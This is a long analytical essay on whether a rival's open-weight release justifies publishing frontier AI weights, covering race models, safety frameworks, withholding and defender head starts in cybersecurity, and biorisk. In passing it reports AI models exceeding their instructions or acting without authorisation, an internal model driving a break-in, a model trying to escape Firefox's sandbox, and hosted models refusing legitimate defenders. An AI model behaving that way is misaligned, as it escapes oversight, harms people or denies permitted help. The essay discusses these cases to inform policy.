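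Some people doubt that the curse is a problem. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical case for doing so. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset conformity in more deferential times. The objection is a good reason not to assume that every dissenting release is a mistake. It is weaker for the few models that could do very great harm, because even if most such releases turned out well, the exceptions could be catastrophic.

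OpenGPT-2 is probably the closest case to the curse in its pure form. The two graduates who published it had no product to sell, and they considered the same dangers as OpenAI but reached a different conclusion. As far as anyone can tell, the release did little harm. Most developers in 2026 had a lot of money at stake, which the curse does not account for.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level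 of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, e, reduces the risk with five teams to 60%. Risk rises with the number of teams because a team that cuts its precautions improves its chance of winning, while the danger it adds matters only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

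Information usually makes the race more dangerous. If two teams each learn their own capability, the risk in the same example rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that finds out it is weak takes bigger risks. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, since a weak team that takes big risks rarely wins. The general result still complicates the case for developers publishing more about their models, because rivals can also use benchmark scores to judge how close they are.

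Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first AI counts, so a team gains nothing by finishing second instead of last. This assumption fits open-weight models poorly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and people still downloaded GLM-5.3 in large numbers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power, which doubles every six months, to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The risk of catastrophe rises with capability and the speed of progress but falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so a slower takeoff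 is usually safer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving early doesn't guarantee winning, but a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan assumed the speed of the race rather than deriving it from data. He took a takeoff of 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He then set the importance of arriving early so that labs would choose to race at that speed. The model's contribution is an estimate of how the labs would behave under a common rule that maximised their joint value.

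| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69. It nearly stops capability research, and most of the remaining progress comes from growth in computing power. Under that rule, labs would accept another month's delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the same delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the chance to take the prize from rivals, and the rest arises because each lab ignores the two-thirds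 of the danger that falls on the others.

The direction of Gan's result is more believable than the 69-month figure, because the figures depend on the scenario he assumed. If he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and competition for the prize no longer explains most of it. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, labs don't choose the speed he assumed, however much arriving early matters to them.

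One lab limiting its own research lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level the rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. By Gan's formula, this delays their arrival by only about two months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three labs followed the same limit.

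In Gan's main case, a small change in one lab's speed has no effect on its rivals, and only a drastic slowdown makes them slow down too. With a smaller prize, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. The labs race because each gains from speed whatever the others do, so even in a race, one lab's decision does not necessarily change what the others do.

Gan finds that labs voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule if they immediately share everything they learn about making models more capable. Each discovery then advances all the labs together, so none can get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research also adds to a danger that they all face equally, so no lab is tempted to ignore the harm to others.

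Gan calls this "open source" in its ideal form, but publishing a model's weights is different because a competitor who downloads them gets the model's abilities without necessarily learning how the developer produced them. The developer may also already be training something better. Gan warns that delayed releases, private research and foreign rivals would weaken the effect. Also, the catastrophe he models is a loss of control over AI, not misuse by people who have downloaded it. His result is a reason to consider sharing research findings, but it doesn't support publishing a model that is good at hacking.

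Neither model is very informative about a contest between a leader and a developer some months behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a two-player model of such a contest from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The players differ in capability, and they weigh the winner's advantage against the harm of losing control without knowing whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the other player speeds up to overtake it. According to the article, this stops when the player behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, convincing Chinese developers that a danger is real may do more than export controls to keep them from exploiting an American pause.

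### Rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks take their rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

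Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to keep to them only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

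OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

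OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because it depends on a particular event and requires a public statement. The other two give their companies more room to decide when rivals have done too little. OpenAI's clause allows one careless release to weaken protections elsewhere, while under Anthropic's, the company would become stricter if its rivals did. All three clauses are about how much protection a model needs, and none of them permits a company to publish weights simply because a rival has.

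Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It loosened its rules because it expected competition to put it in that situation, not in response to a release or other pressure from a particular competitor.

### How small steps add up

A marginal rule can lower the standard for release even if nobody is racing and every developer follows the rule honestly. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of some dangerous ability, and developers agree that a new release may add at most 2 points. The first developer publishes a model that scores 62. The next measures its model against that one and publishes it with a score of 64. After ten such releases, the best open-weight model scores 80, which is 20 points higher than when the developers agreed on the rule.

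If serious danger begins above 70, the sixth release crosses that threshold by going from 70 to 72, and the rule permits it just as it permitted the first. The baseline also cannot fall, because nobody can withdraw published weights, even if a developer later decides that releasing the fifth model was a mistake.

The tenth release does add only 2 points, and blocking it would leave the other 18 in circulation, as a supporter of the marginal rule could point out. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by looking at its own release alone. A comparison with a fixed date would show the total, as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is meant to do. DeepSeek's policy also requires the company to consider its releases in combination with others. Defenders would have a chance to adapt to a 20-point increase over ten years, but might not if it happened over ten weeks.

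The public baseline rose less gradually in 2026. By Z.ai's figures for ExploitBench, Kimi K3 raised the best public score by about 8 points, and GLM-5.3 raised it by another 22 a month later. A strict marginal rule would have flagged GLM-5.3 immediately. For hacking, at least, the main problem that summer was that one developer judged a large step acceptable and took it. This looks more like the unilateralist's curse than a slow decline in standards.

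### What developers actually did

The best evidence that one release can lead to another is OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss in 2025, which it based partly on how close existing open-weight models came to matching its capabilities. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had withheld those models, gpt-oss would have looked riskier by comparison. OpenAI might have released it anyway, since it also stayed below the company's absolute limit, but the earlier releases made the decision easier.

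There is plenty of evidence that AI developers are racing each other, but most of it concerns the speed of development. In June 2026 Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, described "constant leapfrogging" between labs, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Neither statement shows that a company published a particular model's weights because a rival had just done so.

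In several cases in late 2026, one developer's release did not lead another to release. On September 28, a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, OpenAI said it was holding back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. If every release simply made the next developer less careful, we would not expect this decision.

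This evidence is weaker than it appears, however. Customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the fault. OpenAI was also under unusual political pressure, with AI executives due to meet President Trump the day after its announcement. The release of GLM-5.3 had made hacking skills public, but that did not make an unreliable agent safer to sell.

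Anthropic announced two delays on November 30. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Scripps News reports them separately, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats them as one delay. The pause in releases is more relevant here because it concerns models that Anthropic had already built and could have sold.

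The postponed training shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay even when rivals are close. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same article cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it lost more progress with each week of delay than it would have before. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from developing capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

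*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article, gives Anthropic much less credit for the delay. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could check the new one, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as recently as November 9. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research also continued. These are fair criticisms of how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, but they don't show that the delay was invented. The Tech Trenches article itself accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

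Anthropic had made a clearer sacrifice earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. A company that cared only about winning would not have done this. But in February Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause. Its conduct was stricter than its rules required, so it could become less strict without breaking them.

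Amodei hopes that restraint can spread among developers as well as haste, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, other companies usually become much more interested in that practice. Zvi likes the method but worries that recruits may mention a practice mainly to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. It seems likely that Anthropic spreads both responsible practices and pressure to race, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

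Chinese developers also became more careful after GLM-5.3 came out. In June, Axios had warned that American labs might face a government speed limit that Chinese rivals did not. By December, however, DeepSeek had made publication of its most capable models conditional on a safety assessment, and Alibaba and Tencent had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. A falling standard would have allowed them to publish anything up to the level of GLM-5.3, but they held back on hacking ability, perhaps because Chinese officials were growing more worried or because a reputation for helping hackers would be bad for business.

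### Why timing is weak evidence

Many claims that one release caused another depend only on the order of events. For example, Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the day OpenAI postponed its open model, but could not have been responding to the postponement. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone soon after Stable Diffusion came out, and competition may have sped up that decision, even if better filters also contributed, as OpenAI said.

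Two developers may also act alike because someone else influenced both. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios. Someone who knew only the dates might think OpenAI had copied Anthropic's caution. Altman and Brockman published their own proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's essay of November 30. They may have been answering him, but both companies had been under the same public pressure for months, and OpenAI's proposal was about how far AI should surpass people, not delaying a particular model.

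Dated documents can at least rule out some explanations. Anthropic said in its prospectus, filed on October 26, that it had "recently" chosen to delay training, so nothing its rivals did in November can have persuaded it to wait. A developer's written reasons can also help support an explanation, if it recorded them before it knew how people would react. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is one of the few public examples, because it names the rival models that OpenAI compared with its own before publishing.

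## What does withholding achieve if someone else will publish?

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. If another developer publishes one, the delay ends. The value of the delay therefore depends on who has to wait and what defenders repair in the meantime.

### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) sorts the people affected into three groups. Well-resourced attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, can look for a substitute while a developer withholds its model. They might steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers take whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many companies and volunteers who maintain software, most of whom lack the money and methods of an intelligence agency.

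Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λS, and defenders at a rate λD. At a rate of 0.95 a year, an attacker without a substitute has about a 7.9% chance of finding one in any given month. The chance of still having none after twelve months is (1 − 0.95/12)^12, or about 37%. As the steps get shorter than a month, this approaches e^(−0.95), or about 39%. In general, the chance of having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so the chance of having one is 1 − e^(−λt).

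Let q be the model's usefulness to a group. If the developer publishes today, the group has q at time t. If it withholds the model, the group has q only with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing therefore adds q − q(1 − e^(−λt)) = q·e^(−λt) in expectation, which is the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still be without such a model.

In Commey's baseline, λS is 0.95 a year and λD is 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year, the formula gives these results:

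| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic attackers with no substitute | Near 0% | Nearly q |

With these numbers, withholding a model hinders defenders more than it hinders the most capable attackers. This result depends on attackers finding substitutes faster than defenders do, and nobody has measured either rate. Commey also works out a case in which defenders are faster, with rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders. In that case, a release adds 0.82q to the attackers and only 0.22q to the defenders.

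The model may also be more useful to one side than the other. Commey's baseline sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, a release adds more to attackers for roughly the first seven months and more to defenders after that. Two people who accept the same rates could therefore disagree about whom a release helps because one is thinking about the next three months and the other about the next two years.

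### What a rival's release changes

A rival's release is one of several routes to a substitute, and the rates of independent routes add up. If attackers get substitutes through theft and copying at a rate of 0.5 a year and through rivals' releases at 0.45 a year, the total rate, λS, is 0.95 a year. As rivals publish more often, λS rises and withholding achieves less against well-resourced attackers.

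Commey's formulas treat each group's search as independent of the others'. This assumption suits theft, since a government that steals a model does not share it with hospitals, but it suits a rival's release poorly, because anyone can download the weights on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the formulas leave out such shared events, which is a serious gap for the question here.

A shared release makes the biggest difference to opportunistic attackers. Suppose that rivals take five months on average to publish a comparable model, a rate of 2.4 a year. The chance that opportunists still have nothing comparable after a year is e^(−2.4), or about 9%, so the first developer's own release would add only about 0.09q by then, rather than nearly q. Withholding would still have kept the ability from opportunists for an average of about four and a half months of that year. The value of that delay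 depends on how much harm they would have done in those months.

People also need time and equipment to use what they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a national laboratory is far better equipped than a small hospital to use the model on the day the weights come out. Commey tested what happens if defenders and attackers each need time after a release to put the model to use. Publishing at once, with safeguards, was better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders got the model working sooner than well-resourced attackers did.

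Some attackers may already have a comparable model, for example because their government built one. Withholding a model then takes nothing from those attackers, but defenders go without it. A developer could still have good reasons to withhold the model, but those reasons would have to concern other people who might misuse it, or harm that nobody could undo.

### Why the rates do not settle the decision

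The formulas measure how much capability each group gains, but not how much good or harm the group does with it. With half of q, software maintainers might prevent more damage than opportunists cause with all of it, or far less. Commey therefore puts a value on each group's use, adds general benefits of openness such as privacy and competition, and subtracts a penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

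He then compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each of the four is best somewhere:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders a head start, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model hosted or restricted | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

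These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Keeping the model restricted was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The direction in which each assumption moves the shares is more informative. Restriction was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Faster substitution by well-resourced attackers cut restriction's share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Placing a higher value on the general benefits of openness had a larger effect, cutting it from 31.5% to 6.5%. An apparent disagreement about hackers may therefore be about how much privacy, competition and independence from suppliers are worth.

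Commey's baseline assumes that the safeguards inside a published model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled attackers can remove them. That looks too favourable to publication, because opportunists can download a copy from which someone else has already removed the safeguards. CBS News reports that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a label for such copies, brings up more than 8,000 models. Safeguards probably still stop people who act on impulse or do not know that these copies exist, but nobody has produced evidence for the 62% figure.

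### Will defenders finish in time?

Giving selected defenders early access to a model protects people only if the defenders find flaws, write fixes and get them installed before the defender-first window closes and before attackers obtain a comparable model.

Commey calculates the chance of this from the length of the window, τ, and the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying their fixes, μ. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up all the moments from the start of the window to its end gives

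∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λS)t) dt = μ/(μ+λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ+λS) is the chance that defenders would finish first if time were unlimited. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need six months on average (so μ is 2) and the window also lasts six months. These inputs are illustrative; Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5.

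| Situation | Chance of success in a six-month window | Chance with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers cannot get a substitute | 63% | 100% |
| λS = 0.95, Commey's baseline | 52% | 68% |
| λS = 3, because rivals publish sooner | 37% | 40% |
| λS = 3, but defenders work twice as fast (μ = 4) | 55% | 57% |

When rivals publish quickly, withholding a model for longer helps little. Extending the window from six months to forever raises the chance of success only from 37% to 40%, because attackers usually have a substitute within six months. Helping defenders work twice as fast raises it to 55%. A developer that expects a rival's release should therefore focus less on how long it can withhold its own model and more on how quickly its partners can make repairs.

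In Commey's most discouraging example, defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers find a substitute at a rate of 4 a year. A window that nominally gives defenders a full year then succeeds only 11% of the time.

The formula assumes that all selected defenders finish at the same time. In practice, a bank may install a fix within days while a hospital runs the old version for years, and some defenders may never install it. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a chosen recipient leaks the model.

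A developer's statement that restricted access gave defenders a head start is weak evidence, because the developer earns money from that access whether or not it leads to repairs. The dates on which fixes reached users would be much better evidence, but few developers publish them.

### Why equal access can leave defenders no better off

Companies that signed the open letter of July 2026 argued that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those attackers use. But *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) found that giving both sides the same better model can leave defenders roughly where they were.

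They model the contest over each software flaw as a race in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take nine weeks to install the patch everywhere, and the attacker can study it to work out the flaw. A better AI model raises both sides' chance of completing a step in a given week, but it doesn't make users install updates faster.

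A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that with Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance per week of turning it into an exploit. Together, the two steps take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender's weekly chances are 31% for finding the flaw, 31% for writing the patch and 37% for completing the tests. Shipping the patch takes one more week, for a total of about 10.2 weeks. The same calculation with their estimates for the older Opus 4.6 gives the other rows below.

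| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 6.1 weeks |

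These are averages for a single flaw, and they leave out the attacker's option of copying from the patch. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3, partly because the biggest estimated improvement is in building exploits. If only the defender has it, the patch ships before the exploit is ready.

The letter's signatories are right about the last row. Defenders are worst off when only attackers have the better model, and giving it to defenders too halves the attackers' lead. But defenders are still further behind than when both sides had the older model.

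In the full game, an exploit does one unit of damage a week to defenders while nobody has installed the patch, and less as users install it. The defenders' result is −13.79 when both sides have GPT-4o and −13.22, hardly any better, when both have Mythos Preview. Attacks also become more frequent, rising from 0.27 to 0.34 on the researchers' measure. Landolt and colleagues compare this to a Red Queen's race, in which both sides run faster just to stay in place. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, the result improves to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26.

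Withholding the model from everyone doesn't help either, because defenders in this game need a better model than the attackers have, and both sides would keep the older one. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate a best window of 24 weeks. That length depends on how much the developer loses by waiting, a figure they had to choose themselves. If the two sides compete over one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks.

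They also found that writing and testing patches were the abilities that most affected both the number of successful attacks and the defenders' result. This supports the lesson from Commey's formula that early access is most useful to defenders who can quickly turn a discovery into an installed fix.

### Where this result is weak

Nobody has measured the weekly chances in this game. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to estimate them from benchmark results while playing five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They then varied the estimates within the range of the five answers and found that a head start for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because five roles played by one language model are likely to share its mistakes. If its estimate of how hard patches are to test is wrong, agreement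 between the roles will not reveal the error.

The game also gives the whole defending side early access, although Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It also lets defenders watch the attacker's progress on each flaw, which real defenders cannot do.

The game's biggest problem for a developer with rivals is its assumption that attackers stay a generation behind until the window closes. Only one laboratory in the game decides what attackers can use, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work. If a rival publishes a comparable model, attackers move from the third row of the table to the second, and the defenders' advantage disappears even though the first developer has released nothing.

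Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so a 24-week window starting that day would have ended on September 22. Twenty-five days before that date, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits. Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview restricted until the recommended date, but the restriction would have done little to keep attackers a generation behind during the last three and a half weeks.

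A shortened window is still useful. If a defender finds and fixes a flaw in May, an attacker who downloads a model in August cannot use that flaw against anyone who has installed the update. Defenders can also regain their advantage if a developer gives them its next model early, although this protects only the defenders the developer selects.

### What Mozilla did with early access

The best-documented case of a defender using the time well is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic let it search Firefox's code with an early version of Mythos Preview. Two weeks after the model's announcement, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws found in that search, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

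*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a later account by three Mozilla engineers, gives the severity of the 271 flaws. Mozilla rated 180 high, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low. Mozilla also published a sample of the bugs it had recently found with AI assistance, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

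Repairing the flaws took a lot of human work, with more than 100 people contributing code. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, including those it found by other means, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla was an extremely fast defender by the standards of Commey's formula, and it finished this work four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

The jump from 22 fixes to 271 exaggerates the difference between the two Claude models. Between the searches, Mozilla built software that directs a model to one part of the code at a time and makes it prove each suspected bug with a working test. Mozilla credits the improvement to this software as well as to better models. It also found serious bugs with models that anyone could use, so part of the benefit did not depend on access to the withheld one.

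Nobody knows how many attacks the fixes prevented. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit a bug in practice, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. A single serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few privileges that an attacker must also escape. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one way out of the sandbox that an earlier design change had closed. Such changes can block a whole class of attacks without defenders having to find each bug.

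Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for one bug that automated tools had missed. If a model can find such bugs with little effort, defenders can find them too, and Mozilla believes the number of bugs in a program like Firefox is finite. It had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. If Mozilla is right, a defender-first window has a lasting benefit, because every bug repaired during it leaves fewer for attackers to find later.

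New code brings new bugs, though, and Mozilla warns that software written with AI could become too complex for people to understand. Most software also lacks a security team like Mozilla's. A volunteer who maintains a small program might need a year to fix bugs that Mozilla could fix in a week. In that case, early access to a model would reveal many bugs but provide little protection.

### Defenders whom hosted models refused

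Restrictions also hinder defenders. When hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, its staff turned to GLM-5.2. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they used the model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the order of the attack, list the passwords and keys it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Using GLM-5.2 also kept all the attack data and exposed credentials on the company's systems, whereas using a hosted model would have meant sending them elsewhere.

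Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before they need it. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That seems fair, since a hosted model that accepted every such request would help intruders too.

The incident is limited evidence for publishing withheld models. GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable as a model that Anthropic had been selling since February, so Hugging Face needed a model that would carry out the investigation without refusing, rather than one as strong as Mythos Preview. A developer could provide that by giving identified investigators hosted access with fewer filters, although the investigators would then have to send their data outside their organization. Commey also points out that nobody gave the same material to several models under equal conditions, and that nobody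 knows how often hosted models refuse requests from legitimate defenders.

Withholding a model from the public also doesn't protect outsiders from what it does during the developer's own tests. According to Commey, OpenAI's August investigation of the break-in found that an internal research model was the main driver of the attack. OpenAI had not released that model to anyone.

### What attackers reveal on a hosted model

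Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hosted access can expose attackers, because the developer keeps records of what they do. Neither formal model includes this benefit. Criminals can open false accounts and talk a hosted model into helping them, but if the developer discovers them later, it learns their methods, their aims and their targets' names, and can warn the victims. Saxe thinks this risk of exposure discouraged many attackers from using the best models.

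Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed that deterrent in June 2026. He considers the model easy to retrain to accept any request, and points out that eight high-end chips in a warehouse are enough to run it unobserved. He expects a black market, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords, where attackers who cannot afford the chips could rent access from other criminals.

He therefore thinks restricting Mythos was a mistake. Anthropic's staff could watch for misuse of Mythos because it ran on private servers, whereas anyone could get the open-weight model and use it in secret. He would rather give defenders the best models quickly, even if some attackers also get hosted access to them.

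Saxe overstates how good GLM-5.2 was. He cites reports that it nearly equalled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but the American government's tests did not support them. He also offers little evidence that the fear of exposure had held attackers back, which would be hard to prove. But his argument about secrecy doesn't depend on the exact scores, and it became stronger when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

It also supports keeping weights private after a rival has published. As long as the best hosted models are clearly better than the best downloadable ones, attackers have to choose between a stronger tool that leaves records and a weaker one that doesn't. If a developer publishes the weights of its best model, attackers can use the stronger tool without leaving records. This is a reason to offer a model through monitored accounts, but not to keep it from nearly everyone, as Anthropic did in April. Limiting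 a model to a small circle of users denies most attackers the tool, while wide hosted access lets defenders use it and exposes some of the attackers who try.

### Why a short delay may matter in biology

Amodei argued in the statement that Anthropic published in July that defences against pathogens take years to build. If he is right, a delay of a few months is too short to build them, and the case for such a delay depends on how many people might die in each month that a dangerous model is public.

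In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the author guesses that open-weight models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation if they could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. In most years nothing would happen. Almost all of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid, which the author says killed around 30 million people.

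The estimate implies that each month of delay would save about 8,300 lives in expectation, but the figures behind it aren't quite consistent. The author puts the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, and 0.1% of 30 million deaths is 30,000, not 100,000. Reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33% or a deadlier disease. The author calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people want to start a pandemic. Even the lower figure comes to 2,500 expected deaths a month, which would justify considerable commercial inconvenience.

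The estimate compares a world that has such open-weight models with one that has none. If a rival is going to publish in four months, a developer that withholds its model can prevent at most four months of the added risk, plus whatever a second public model would add later. It prevents those four months of risk only if the danger ends on a date that doesn't depend on when such a model is published. This could happen if governments were already introducing strict screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which the author thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. If nobody starts work on screening until a dangerous model is public, a delay postpones the same period of danger and saves far fewer lives.

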